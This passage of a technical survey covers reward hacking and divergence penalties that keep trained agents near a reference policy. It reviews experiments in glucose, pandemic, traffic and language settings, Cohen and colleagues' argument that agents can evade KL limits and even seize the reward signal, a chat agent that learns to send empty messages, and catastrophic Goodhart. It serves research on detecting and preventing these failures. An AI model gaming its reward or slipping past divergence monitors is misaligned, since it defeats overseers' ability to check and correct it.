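$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

The left side is the agent's gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations, which is what designers want to know. On the right, the first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, which they can measure. The square root is the most that the proxy's errors could have contributed to that gain. A share $1 - r^2$ of the proxy's variance on the reference's steps is unrelated to the true reward. An agent can exploit this share by spending more time where the proxy overstates the true reward, and it can gain more this way the further it moves from the reference.

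A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor $1/r$, because the penalty for divergence also grows as $r$ falls. For a given divergence, the largest gain the bound can guarantee is half of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at a correlation of 0.8, but only about a tenth of it at 0.2.

Take a correlation of 0.8, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$, and an agent that has gained one standard deviation in proxy reward. If its divergence from the reference is 1, the bound is

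$$\frac{1 - 0.6 \times 1}{0.8} = 0.5,$$

and the agent has certainly gained at least half a standard deviation in true reward. If the divergence is 4, the bound is

$$\frac{1 - 0.6 \times 2}{0.8} = -0.25.$$

The negative result means that the correlation, the proxy gain and the divergence no longer rule out hacking, but it doesn't show that the second agent is hacking. The same three values are also compatible with a true gain of up to 1.84 standard deviations. With this correlation and proxy gain, the guarantee holds only up to a divergence of about 2.8. Beyond that, an excellent agent and a hacking agent can have the same three values.

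### Experiments with insulin, lockdowns and traffic

Laidlaw and colleagues use the divergence to steer training rather than to raise alarms. Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in a complex environment, so they estimate the divergence with a second network, called a discriminator.

1. Run the agent and the reference separately and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which of the two policies a recorded step came from. A perfectly trained one outputs $d(s,a) = \ln \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}$.
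3. Subtract a penalty proportional to $e^{d(s,a)}$ from the proxy reward of each step, so that steps the reference rarely takes cost the most.
4. Train the agent on the adjusted reward for a while, then start again.

The references for glucose, the pandemic and traffic are learned copies of other controllers or of people's decisions, a complication the next section discusses. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for glucose and traffic. Less negative numbers are better.

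| Policy | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Proxy with action-based KL penalty | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Proxy with action-based chi-squared penalty | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| Proxy with occupancy-based chi-squared penalty | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

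Training on the proxy alone led to severe hacking in all three environments. In the glucose simulator, the action-based penalties prevented this but left the agent no better than the reference, while the occupancy-based penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward. In traffic, all three penalties in the table brought a clear improvement, so the choice between them mattered less. In the pandemic simulator, even the occupancy-based penalty closed only 11% of the gap. A variant that compared only the states, without the actions, did somewhat better in the pandemic simulator (−10.68) but barely improved on the reference in traffic (−2.18).

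The two kinds of distance coincide for a language model, so only the choice between chi-squared and KL divergence remains. The median result was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference. But when another language model compared the responses with the reference's, the win rates for the five KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one run had hacked its reward. The win rates for the chi-squared runs were all between 52% and 54%. The "true" reward in this experiment was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it too with enough training.

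All these figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers couldn't identify without measuring the true reward. The results depend heavily on this strength. In the glucose simulator, the occupancy-based result fell from about −47.5 to −93.3 at a quarter of the best strength and to −113.3 at five times that strength, both worse than the reference. The −113.3 is odd, because a strong penalty should keep the agent near the reference, and it may come from the approximations in training. In traffic, halving the strength from 0.00002 to 0.00001 changed the median from −1.35 to −54.35. The theorem prescribes a strength, $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but designers have to know $r$ to use it.

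The results support the view that hacking agents reach states the reference policy seldom reaches. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them, because Laidlaw and colleagues report how well the agents performed but not how far the good ones had moved from the reference policy.

### How the guarantee depends on the reference

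Passing the test shows only that an agent does at least as well as the reference, so the guarantee is weaker when the reference is poor. In the pandemic simulator the reference scores −12.26 when −2.65 is possible, so an agent could exploit the missing political cost, score −12 and still count as not hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove the corollary that if the reference is close to the best possible policy, any agent with a positive bound is at least as close.

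The reference also determines whether a proxy is good. Among normal drivers, average speed correlates with short commutes. If the reference often blocked the ramp, fast traffic might correlate with long commutes, and the same proxy could fail the condition.

The correlation is an assumption because its formula contains the true reward. People could estimate it by rating a sample of the reference's steps, which are familiar behaviour that they can judge fairly well. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference's steps is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. But checking that error also requires ratings of the true reward. Moderate mistakes in estimating the correlation can change the bound's sign. For an agent with a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a divergence of 2, the bound is 0.19 if the correlation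 is 0.8 and −0.22 if it is 0.6.

For weak proxies, the guarantee hardly ever applies. The bound is positive only if the proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and an agent with divergence $\chi^2$ can gain at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. An agent therefore has to achieve about 44% of the largest possible gain when the correlation $r$ is 0.9, and about 95% when it is 0.3, which leaves almost no room for moves that don't raise the proxy.

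The bound doesn't apply outside the reference's support. If the reference driver never crossed the bridge, the informed driver would have no guarantee, however large the proxy gain. Even within the support, the bound may provide no guarantee. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. They construct others in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy, so designers can't tell from the correlation alone which case they are in.

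### Training for the worst compatible reward

A correlation of 0.8 doesn't single out one true reward, because many different rewards have that correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a given agent, they derive a formula for this worst reward. It is low wherever the agent spends unusually much time compared with the reference, after allowing for what the proxy says about those places. If $g$ is the agent's proxy gain in standard deviations, its true gain under the worst reward is

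$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) - g^2}.$$

Subtracting $g^2$ makes the penalty smaller than in the earlier bound. The correlation determines how the part of the agent's movement that directly increases the proxy reward affects the true reward, so only the rest of the movement can do unexpected harm. Changing the minus sign in front of the penalty to a plus gives the largest possible true gain, which is the source of the 1.84 above. The table uses a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.

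| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 | 1.84 |

The new formula leaves no uncertainty at a divergence of 1, because the agent has moved only in the direction that the proxy rewards. But algebra shows that the old and new bounds reach zero at the same divergence for any correlation and any positive proxy gain, so a test for hacking clears exactly the same agents with either bound. The new bound does change the size of the guarantee, and therefore which agent training favours.

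Liu and colleagues trained agents in the same five kinds of environment. Their agents did better under the worst compatible reward than agents trained with the earlier method, and about as well under the true reward. The first result is partly expected, since they trained their agents to do well under the worst compatible reward. In a broader test in the traffic and pandemic simulators, they sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations. The new agents had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, including ones they hadn't been trained for.

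Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited states the reference never reached, because the discriminator had been trained too little to detect them. More training substantially reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator detected no such states for any agent, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare events. A monitor would have the same difficulty, most of all with behaviour that the reference's record covers least. They excluded runs that went beyond the reference's coverage from their worst-case reward calculations, because the worst reward there has no lower limit.

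Choosing the correlation also remains a problem. Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier method for using the true reward to choose its penalty. They instead pick the correlation whose agent has the best worst-case result, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. This procedure doesn't need the true reward, but it doesn't measure the correlation. They say there is no principled way to choose the correlation yet, so one can't be sure which worst case is relevant.

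Preparing for every compatible reward can also make an agent too cautious, since many of those rewards are absurd. A second version of the method therefore limits the rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. Designers can then use the weights of the worst reward to see which feature the agent is most likely to neglect. The restriction helps if the list of features is right. When the true reward contained features missing from the list, this version lost much of its advantage, while the unrestricted version's performance hardly changed.

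### Repairing the proxy with human comparisons

Both methods keep the agent close to the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that if the reference is weak, there may be no penalty strength that gives a nearly optimal agent. The results of Laidlaw and colleagues partly support this. In the glucose simulator, their agent came close to the best result despite a much weaker reference, but in the pandemic simulator it stayed near the reference and far below what was possible. The pandemic proxy also leaves out a category of costs, so the reference may not be the only reason the agent fell short.

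The alternative is to change the proxy. Preference-based reward repair adds a learned correction $g(s,a,s')$ to the proxy reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. It repeats three steps.

1. Train an agent on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Run this agent and the reference, and show a person pairs of runs, one from each. The person says which run is better.
3. Adjust the correction so that the repaired reward agrees with the person's answers.

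Many corrections would agree with the same answers. Suppose the agent blocks the ramp, the reference merges and the person prefers the merging. The correction could raise the reward for everything the reference did, including its mistakes, or lower the reward for blocking the ramp. To favour the second, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\left[g(\tau_{\mathrm{better}})^2\right],$$

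where $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction over a run $\tau$. The first term penalises disagreement with the person. The second covers the pairs $D^+$ that the original proxy already ranked correctly, and keeps the correction near zero there. The third covers the remaining pairs $D^-$ and keeps the correction near zero on the run that the person preferred, so most of the change has to come from lowering the reward of the worse run. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, in case the proxy's errors don't follow this pattern. Without the last two terms, the repaired reward overvalued poor actions of the reference, and the results were worse and less stable in all four environments.

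Here a person compares the agent with the reference and decides whether any difference is good or bad, so a difference no longer counts against the agent automatically. The person would prefer an informed driver who crosses the bridge safely to the reference driver, whereas a divergence measure would have flagged the informed driver. The reference can therefore be quite poor. The references in the glucose and traffic simulators learned from only a handful of demonstrations, and the method still matched or beat all the alternatives when the reference was a network with random settings.

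The repaired rewards produced agents that outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. These agents also did better than agents trained on the unrepaired proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. Under strict conditions, the agent is guaranteed to earn at least as much true reward as the reference once further rounds no longer change it. The comparisons must be free of errors and cover every pair of runs the two policies can produce, the person must judge each run by how far its choices fall short of the best ones, and the repaired reward must agree with every answer the person gives. The guarantee holds because the person has by then compared the agent's runs with the reference's, and an agent that is optimal under a reward that agrees with those answers can't be worse than the reference.

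In the experiments, the simulator rather than a person produced the answers, using the true reward with some random noise. A real judge may not have access to the true reward. In a gardening task in both sets of experiments, an agent can stand in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. A person who sees only what the agent sees might prefer that run, and the correction would then make the proxy worse. Even with simulated answers, the repair didn't always last. In the glucose simulator, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the agent's true reward fall again.

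## When the reference is a learned copy of the people it stands for

The policy people trust is often their own. A company may be happy for an agent to do whatever its experienced staff would do. But the staff can't say how likely they would be to take each possible action at every step, so the company trains a model to predict this and compares the agent with the model. Laidlaw and colleagues used learned copies of this kind as the references in their glucose, pandemic and traffic experiments. The usual reference for a language model is also a learned copy, a network trained to predict text that people wrote. Laidlaw and colleagues could run their copies in a simulator and measure how well they did. When a copy can't be tested this way, people trust it because they trust the people it imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether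 an agent that stays close to such a copy also stays close to the people.

### Two small distances and an infinite one

Training a copy raises the probabilities it gives to what the people actually did, which makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{people}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{copy}})$ small. That divergence is an average over the people's actions, while a monitor measures $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{copy}})$, an average over the agent's actions. Designers want to know $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{people}})$. Cohen and colleagues prove with a single yes-or-no action that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the first two divergences don't limit the third in the way ordinary distances would. With ordinary distances, a house and a station that are each within a kilometre of a church are at most two kilometres apart.

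Suppose the people who clean the office never block the camera, but the copy gives this action a probability of 1%. The people's divergence from the copy is $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$ nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the copy has zero divergence from it. But this agent blocks the camera 1% of the time and the people never do, so its divergence from the people is infinite.

The gap does not depend on the infinity. If the people block the camera on one occasion in a million and the agent blocks it every time, the agent is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the copy and 13.8 nats from the people. The copy overstates the action's probability by a factor of 10,000, but this error hardly affects its training score because the action almost never appears in training.

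### Why a careful predictor can't rule out simple behaviour

To see whether a better copy would remove such errors, Cohen and colleagues study an ideal one, a Bayesian predictor. It starts with many candidate descriptions of the people and gives each a weight. Candidates that predict the people's actions well gain weight, and the copy's forecast is the weighted average of their forecasts. In Solomonoff induction, the version used here, the candidates are all possible computer programs that make such forecasts. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler descriptions start with more weight.

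When a situation is unlike any in the record, candidates that fitted the record equally well may disagree. The average then gives some probability to each of their answers, and the proof shows how an agent can use this.

1. Take any candidate, and an event $E$ that has never happened so far.
2. Write a twin of the candidate that makes the same forecasts until $E$ happens and afterwards forecasts a policy that earns nearly the maximum proxy reward.
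3. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its starting weight is $2^{-\Delta}$ times the candidate's.
4. Because $E$ hasn't happened yet, the candidate and its twin have made identical forecasts of every recorded action. The record can't change the ratio of their weights, however long it is.
5. Every candidate has such a twin, so when $E$ happens, the twins hold at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The copy therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability it has under the high-reward policy.
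6. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then at most $\Delta$ bits, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

An agent can thus switch to the high-reward policy and follow it for the rest of its existence while adding at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, to its total divergence from the copy. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the switch adds at most about 69 nats, whether the agent then acts for a hundred steps or a hundred million. The agent doesn't have to diverge at all before $E$ happens, since it can imitate the copy until then.

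The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,p) + d,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the proxy reward, $v$ is the reward that the policy must exceed, $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant for the remaining code. A reward that merely adds up numbers from a sensor has a short program. The term with $v$ and $p$ is harder to interpret, but a rough count suggests that it is modest. If $p$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, a program needs some 20 bits to state the exponent, and a further 7 or so bring $v$ within 1% of the best attainable reward.

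The formula doesn't include the people's actual character, so the bound is the same even if they would never switch. The bound doesn't depend on differing beliefs about the world either, because in the theorem the agent plans with the same predictor's forecasts of its surroundings. The problem comes only from the copy's incomplete information about the people.

The claim that the switch is harmful rests on a further assumption. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could permanently get maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal away from people, and that is clever enough to find out how. If the proxy's maximum were harmless, the theorem would be no cause for concern.

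### Why more data helps so slowly

More data affects the bound mainly by leaving fewer simple events that are still new. Once an event is in the record, the candidates have already had to forecast what the people did next, so the agent needs a new event that takes longer to describe. For example, the simplest thing that was new to an adult last month would take more words to describe than the simple things that are constantly new to a baby in its second month.

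Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "the clock reaches step $T$", which are always new when they happen. Some very large numbers are short to write. For example, $10^{100}$ takes a few symbols, while most numbers near it take a hundred digits. So however long the record is, some later step has a short description.

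That step may come long after any real agent has stopped running, so the proof is less worrying than it sounds. In practice, it matters how often simple new events occur while the agent is running. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training data. This is an analogy, but it does address how often new events occur.

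### Ten nats over a thousand steps

The theorem limits the total divergence over the agent's whole life, while monitors often average over steps. Suppose the copy behaves oddly in one run out of 22,000, and an agent always behaves as the copy does in those runs. The agent's total divergence is $\ln 22{,}000 \approx 10$ nats. Over 1,000 steps, that is 0.01 nats a step, whereas the two drivers at the bridge diverge by 2.65 nats at a single fork. A threshold on the mean would have to be very low to catch this agent, even though the copy almost never produces runs like the agent's.

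Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence. A monitor that relies on the total has the opposite problem, because harmless habits add up too. An agent whose phrasing differs from the copy's by 0.01 nats at every step also reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps. Knowing when the divergence occurs helps, since a switch to a new policy tends to concentrate it in a few steps.

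They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities without taking logarithms, gives a worse result even if the reference is a perfect copy. Moving one percentage point of probability adds the same amount to this distance whichever action receives it, so an agent with a limit on the distance moves as much probability as it can to the actions that are best for the proxy. KL divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the reference never takes. The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger measures stay finite in that case, which makes them weaker limits on an agent.

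### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The student was played by Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reference was the version of Mixtral trained only to predict text. Its training minimises the same divergence from the source of its data, though it isn't an explicit Bayesian predictor.

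Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty for divergence but couldn't find a strength that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode and built a network that could choose how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token.

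With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the rating model scores as neutral, at 0.5. That is a mediocre score for one reply, but empty messages are short, so many more of them fit into an episode. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for them to change the spacing or make empty messages certain, but they used most of it to make empty messages more likely and partly succeeded.

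Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once a transcript contains several empty exchanges, the reference predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the same budget, the divergence per token halved. But the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents.

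GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less training on the reward.

| Less trained policy | More trained policy | Less trained one better | Less trained one more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Reference | 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents | 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

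These results come from three training runs at each budget. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because the agent had learned to get much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a well-trained agent does with its budget, but the results therefore don't show how often training leads to silence.

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 teaching conversations (the odds that correspond to 10 nats). If they are right, the agents that stayed within 10 nats of the copy were more than 10 nats from the people. But they are guessing about the training data, and nobody counted such conversations. A large collection of text could contain a fair number of damaged transcripts with empty lines.

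Cohen and colleagues also say they did not verify one premise of their argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal here, but optimality isn't what makes it simple. The experiment supports the rest of the argument, that the copy gives noticeable probability to simple behaviour that people hardly ever show, and that an agent in training can find that behaviour and amplify it.

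### Taking the lowest plausible probability

They propose changing the copy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had already described an imitator that also weighs many candidate descriptions of a person but doesn't average them. It keeps the leading candidates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act.

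A candidate with weight $w_i$ counts as a leading one if

$$w_i \ge \alpha \sum_{j:\, w_j \ge w_i} w_j,$$

so a smaller $\alpha$ admits more candidates. Suppose three candidates remain for how the office staff deal with a spill.

| Candidate | Weight | Mop | Fetch a cloth | Hose down the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
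| Weighted average | | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Lowest value | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, all three candidates count. The ordinary copy gives hosing a probability of 4%, so an agent that always hoses the floor is only $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ nats away from it. The pessimistic copy gives hosing zero probability, so the same agent is infinitely far from it. The pessimistic copy also asks for help 40% of the time.

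If the people's true policy is among the leading candidates, the lowest value can't exceed the people's own probability for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{low}}) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{people}}).$$

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic copy is therefore within 10 nats of the people, an inference that failed for the ordinary copy. Cohen and colleagues describe using the pessimistic copy as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

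The inequality works in only one direction. If the staff are like candidate A, an agent that behaves exactly like them still has a divergence of $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.53$ nats from the pessimistic copy. A monitor that used this copy would be better protected against misses but would raise more false alarms, especially where the candidates disagree.

### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

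The true policy has to be among the candidates at the start and stay among the leading ones. It stays there with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight, so $\alpha$ must be well below $w$. But designers can't know $w$ without knowing the true policy. In the example, $\alpha = 0.2$ would exclude candidate C and reduce the requests from 40% to 10%. If the staff were really like C, the copy would then give mopping a probability of 0.8 instead of their 0.5, and the guarantee would fail.

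Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking can't stay above any fixed positive level forever. However, the bound is useless for estimating the actual number of requests. With two actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the right side is about $5 \times 10^{19}$, which would allow a request at every step for longer than any system will run.

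Their small simulation is more encouraging. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four features at random with probabilities that suit each client. The imitator starts with about half a million candidate descriptions of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client wanted a recommendation. Clients leave when their recommendations clearly follow the wrong pattern, and no client left. But the candidates were set up to include the true description, and nobody can list half a million candidates that are sure to include an accurate description of a real employee.

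When Cohen and colleagues proposed the pessimistic copy as a reference in 2024, they had no practical way to build one. The definition requires weighting a vast class of candidates and taking the lowest forecast among the leading ones at every step, whereas standard training produces a single network whose forecasts resemble an average. They suggest that several separately trained models might serve as the leading candidates. But models trained on the same text might all miss the same possibility, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

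Frequent requests are also a bigger burden in language than in the restaurant example. If the models leave a 1% probability of asking at each token, a 200-token reply finishes without a request only about 13% of the time.

### Several models in place of one

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that comes close to such an approximation, although it has a different purpose, which is to combine several models when some may be malicious and nobody knows which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. After $R$ rejected responses, the algorithm abstains.

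With $s = 1$, each round produces a response with the lowest probability that any model gives it. If A, B and C in the table were three models, one round would produce mopping with probability 0.5, fetching a cloth with probability 0.1, and nothing with probability 0.4, just as the pessimistic imitator does. Three rounds would reduce the probability of abstention to $0.4^3$, or about 6%. However, over $R$ rounds, the risk of a harmful response can be up to $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This guarantee requires $s$ of the models to be safe, but it doesn't require any of them to describe a person exactly.

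The main obstacle is that language models trained separately may agree on very little. A long answer can be phrased in many ways, and the overlap between two models' output probabilities can shrink exponentially with the answer's length. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random gives a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ produced no such pictures in 30 prompts. It abstained in 37% of cases with one round and in none with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and Kalai and colleagues present the test only as a check that the mechanism works. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure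 Generative AI* (2025), argues that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes identifying such models from their record of rejected responses and excluding them.

Other recent theory studies asking for help under weaker assumptions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make irreparable mistakes and ask a mentor what to do. The agent asks when a state is far from any it has met before, on the assumption that what it has learned carries over to similar states. It has no list of candidate descriptions to compare. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero.

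They compare the rewards that the agent and the mentor would each earn from the same starting point. A comparison made only in the agent's own states would make an agent that has already ruined everything look as good as the mentor, because by then no action makes any difference.

But learning is slow when states have many independent features. The upper bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and $10^{22}$ times as many with ten. The agent also needs a distance measure under which two states are close only if the same action is right in both.

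### Rare and extreme errors in the reward

Even if the copy is perfect, an agent can be close to the people in KL divergence and still exploit its reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, from heavy-tailed errors, for which this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

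Suppose the reference makes errors above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. An agent that produces them 1% of the time adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, at a cost of

$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}.$$

If the agent instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. It can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence by making its errors larger and rarer, while its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, gaining 10 this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however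 large the errors were.

They note that applying KL divergence to occupancy measures doesn't help. The chi-squared divergence from the previous section does detect these changes, with values of about 100,000 for the first agent and 100 million for the second.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found the rewards broadly consistent with light tails. A search for responses with extreme rewards found nothing that an agent could exploit while staying close to the reference. Using the best result 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence from the reference and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more likely where rewards come from the world, as with a trading agent whose reward is its profits. A reward with an upper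 and lower limit rules out this failure, but not the one in the Mixtral experiment, where the reward for each reply was between 0 and 1.

Light tails aren't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when tails are light and errors are independent of the true reward, loosening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. But in earlier experiments by other researchers, true performance fell as training on a reward model continued. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward aren't independent, because the features a reward model scores too highly are often ones people dislike.

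Designers can also make the reward pessimistic instead of the copy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a reward model so that it tends to underrate responses. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from a reference, but policies trained with the pessimistic one did better without it, so the comparison with a reference was unnecessary in that experiment.

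## Teacher models asked to continue a student's reasoning

On-policy distillation, another common way of training language models, gets its whole training signal from comparison with a trusted model. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, gives its own probabilities for every token of that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The purpose is to improve the student rather than to catch reward hacking, but the method relies on the same assumption as the Polynomaly detectors, that a trusted model gives sensible probabilities in situations another model has created. In 2026 several groups measured how well that assumption holds.

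### Scoring the student's own text

The student writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$, one token at a time. At each position $t$, both models read the problem and the student's text so far, $y_{<t}$, and the loss adds up their divergences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right].$$

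A monitor would compare the terms of this sum with a threshold, whereas distillation trains the student to reduce them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, estimate each term from the one token the student wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the estimate is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, and training makes the student less likely to write that token.

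An older approach trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote. The student never practises getting out of its own mistakes, so one mistake leads it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps. On average, it spends one step off course if it always recovers by the next step, and 37 steps off course if it never recovers.

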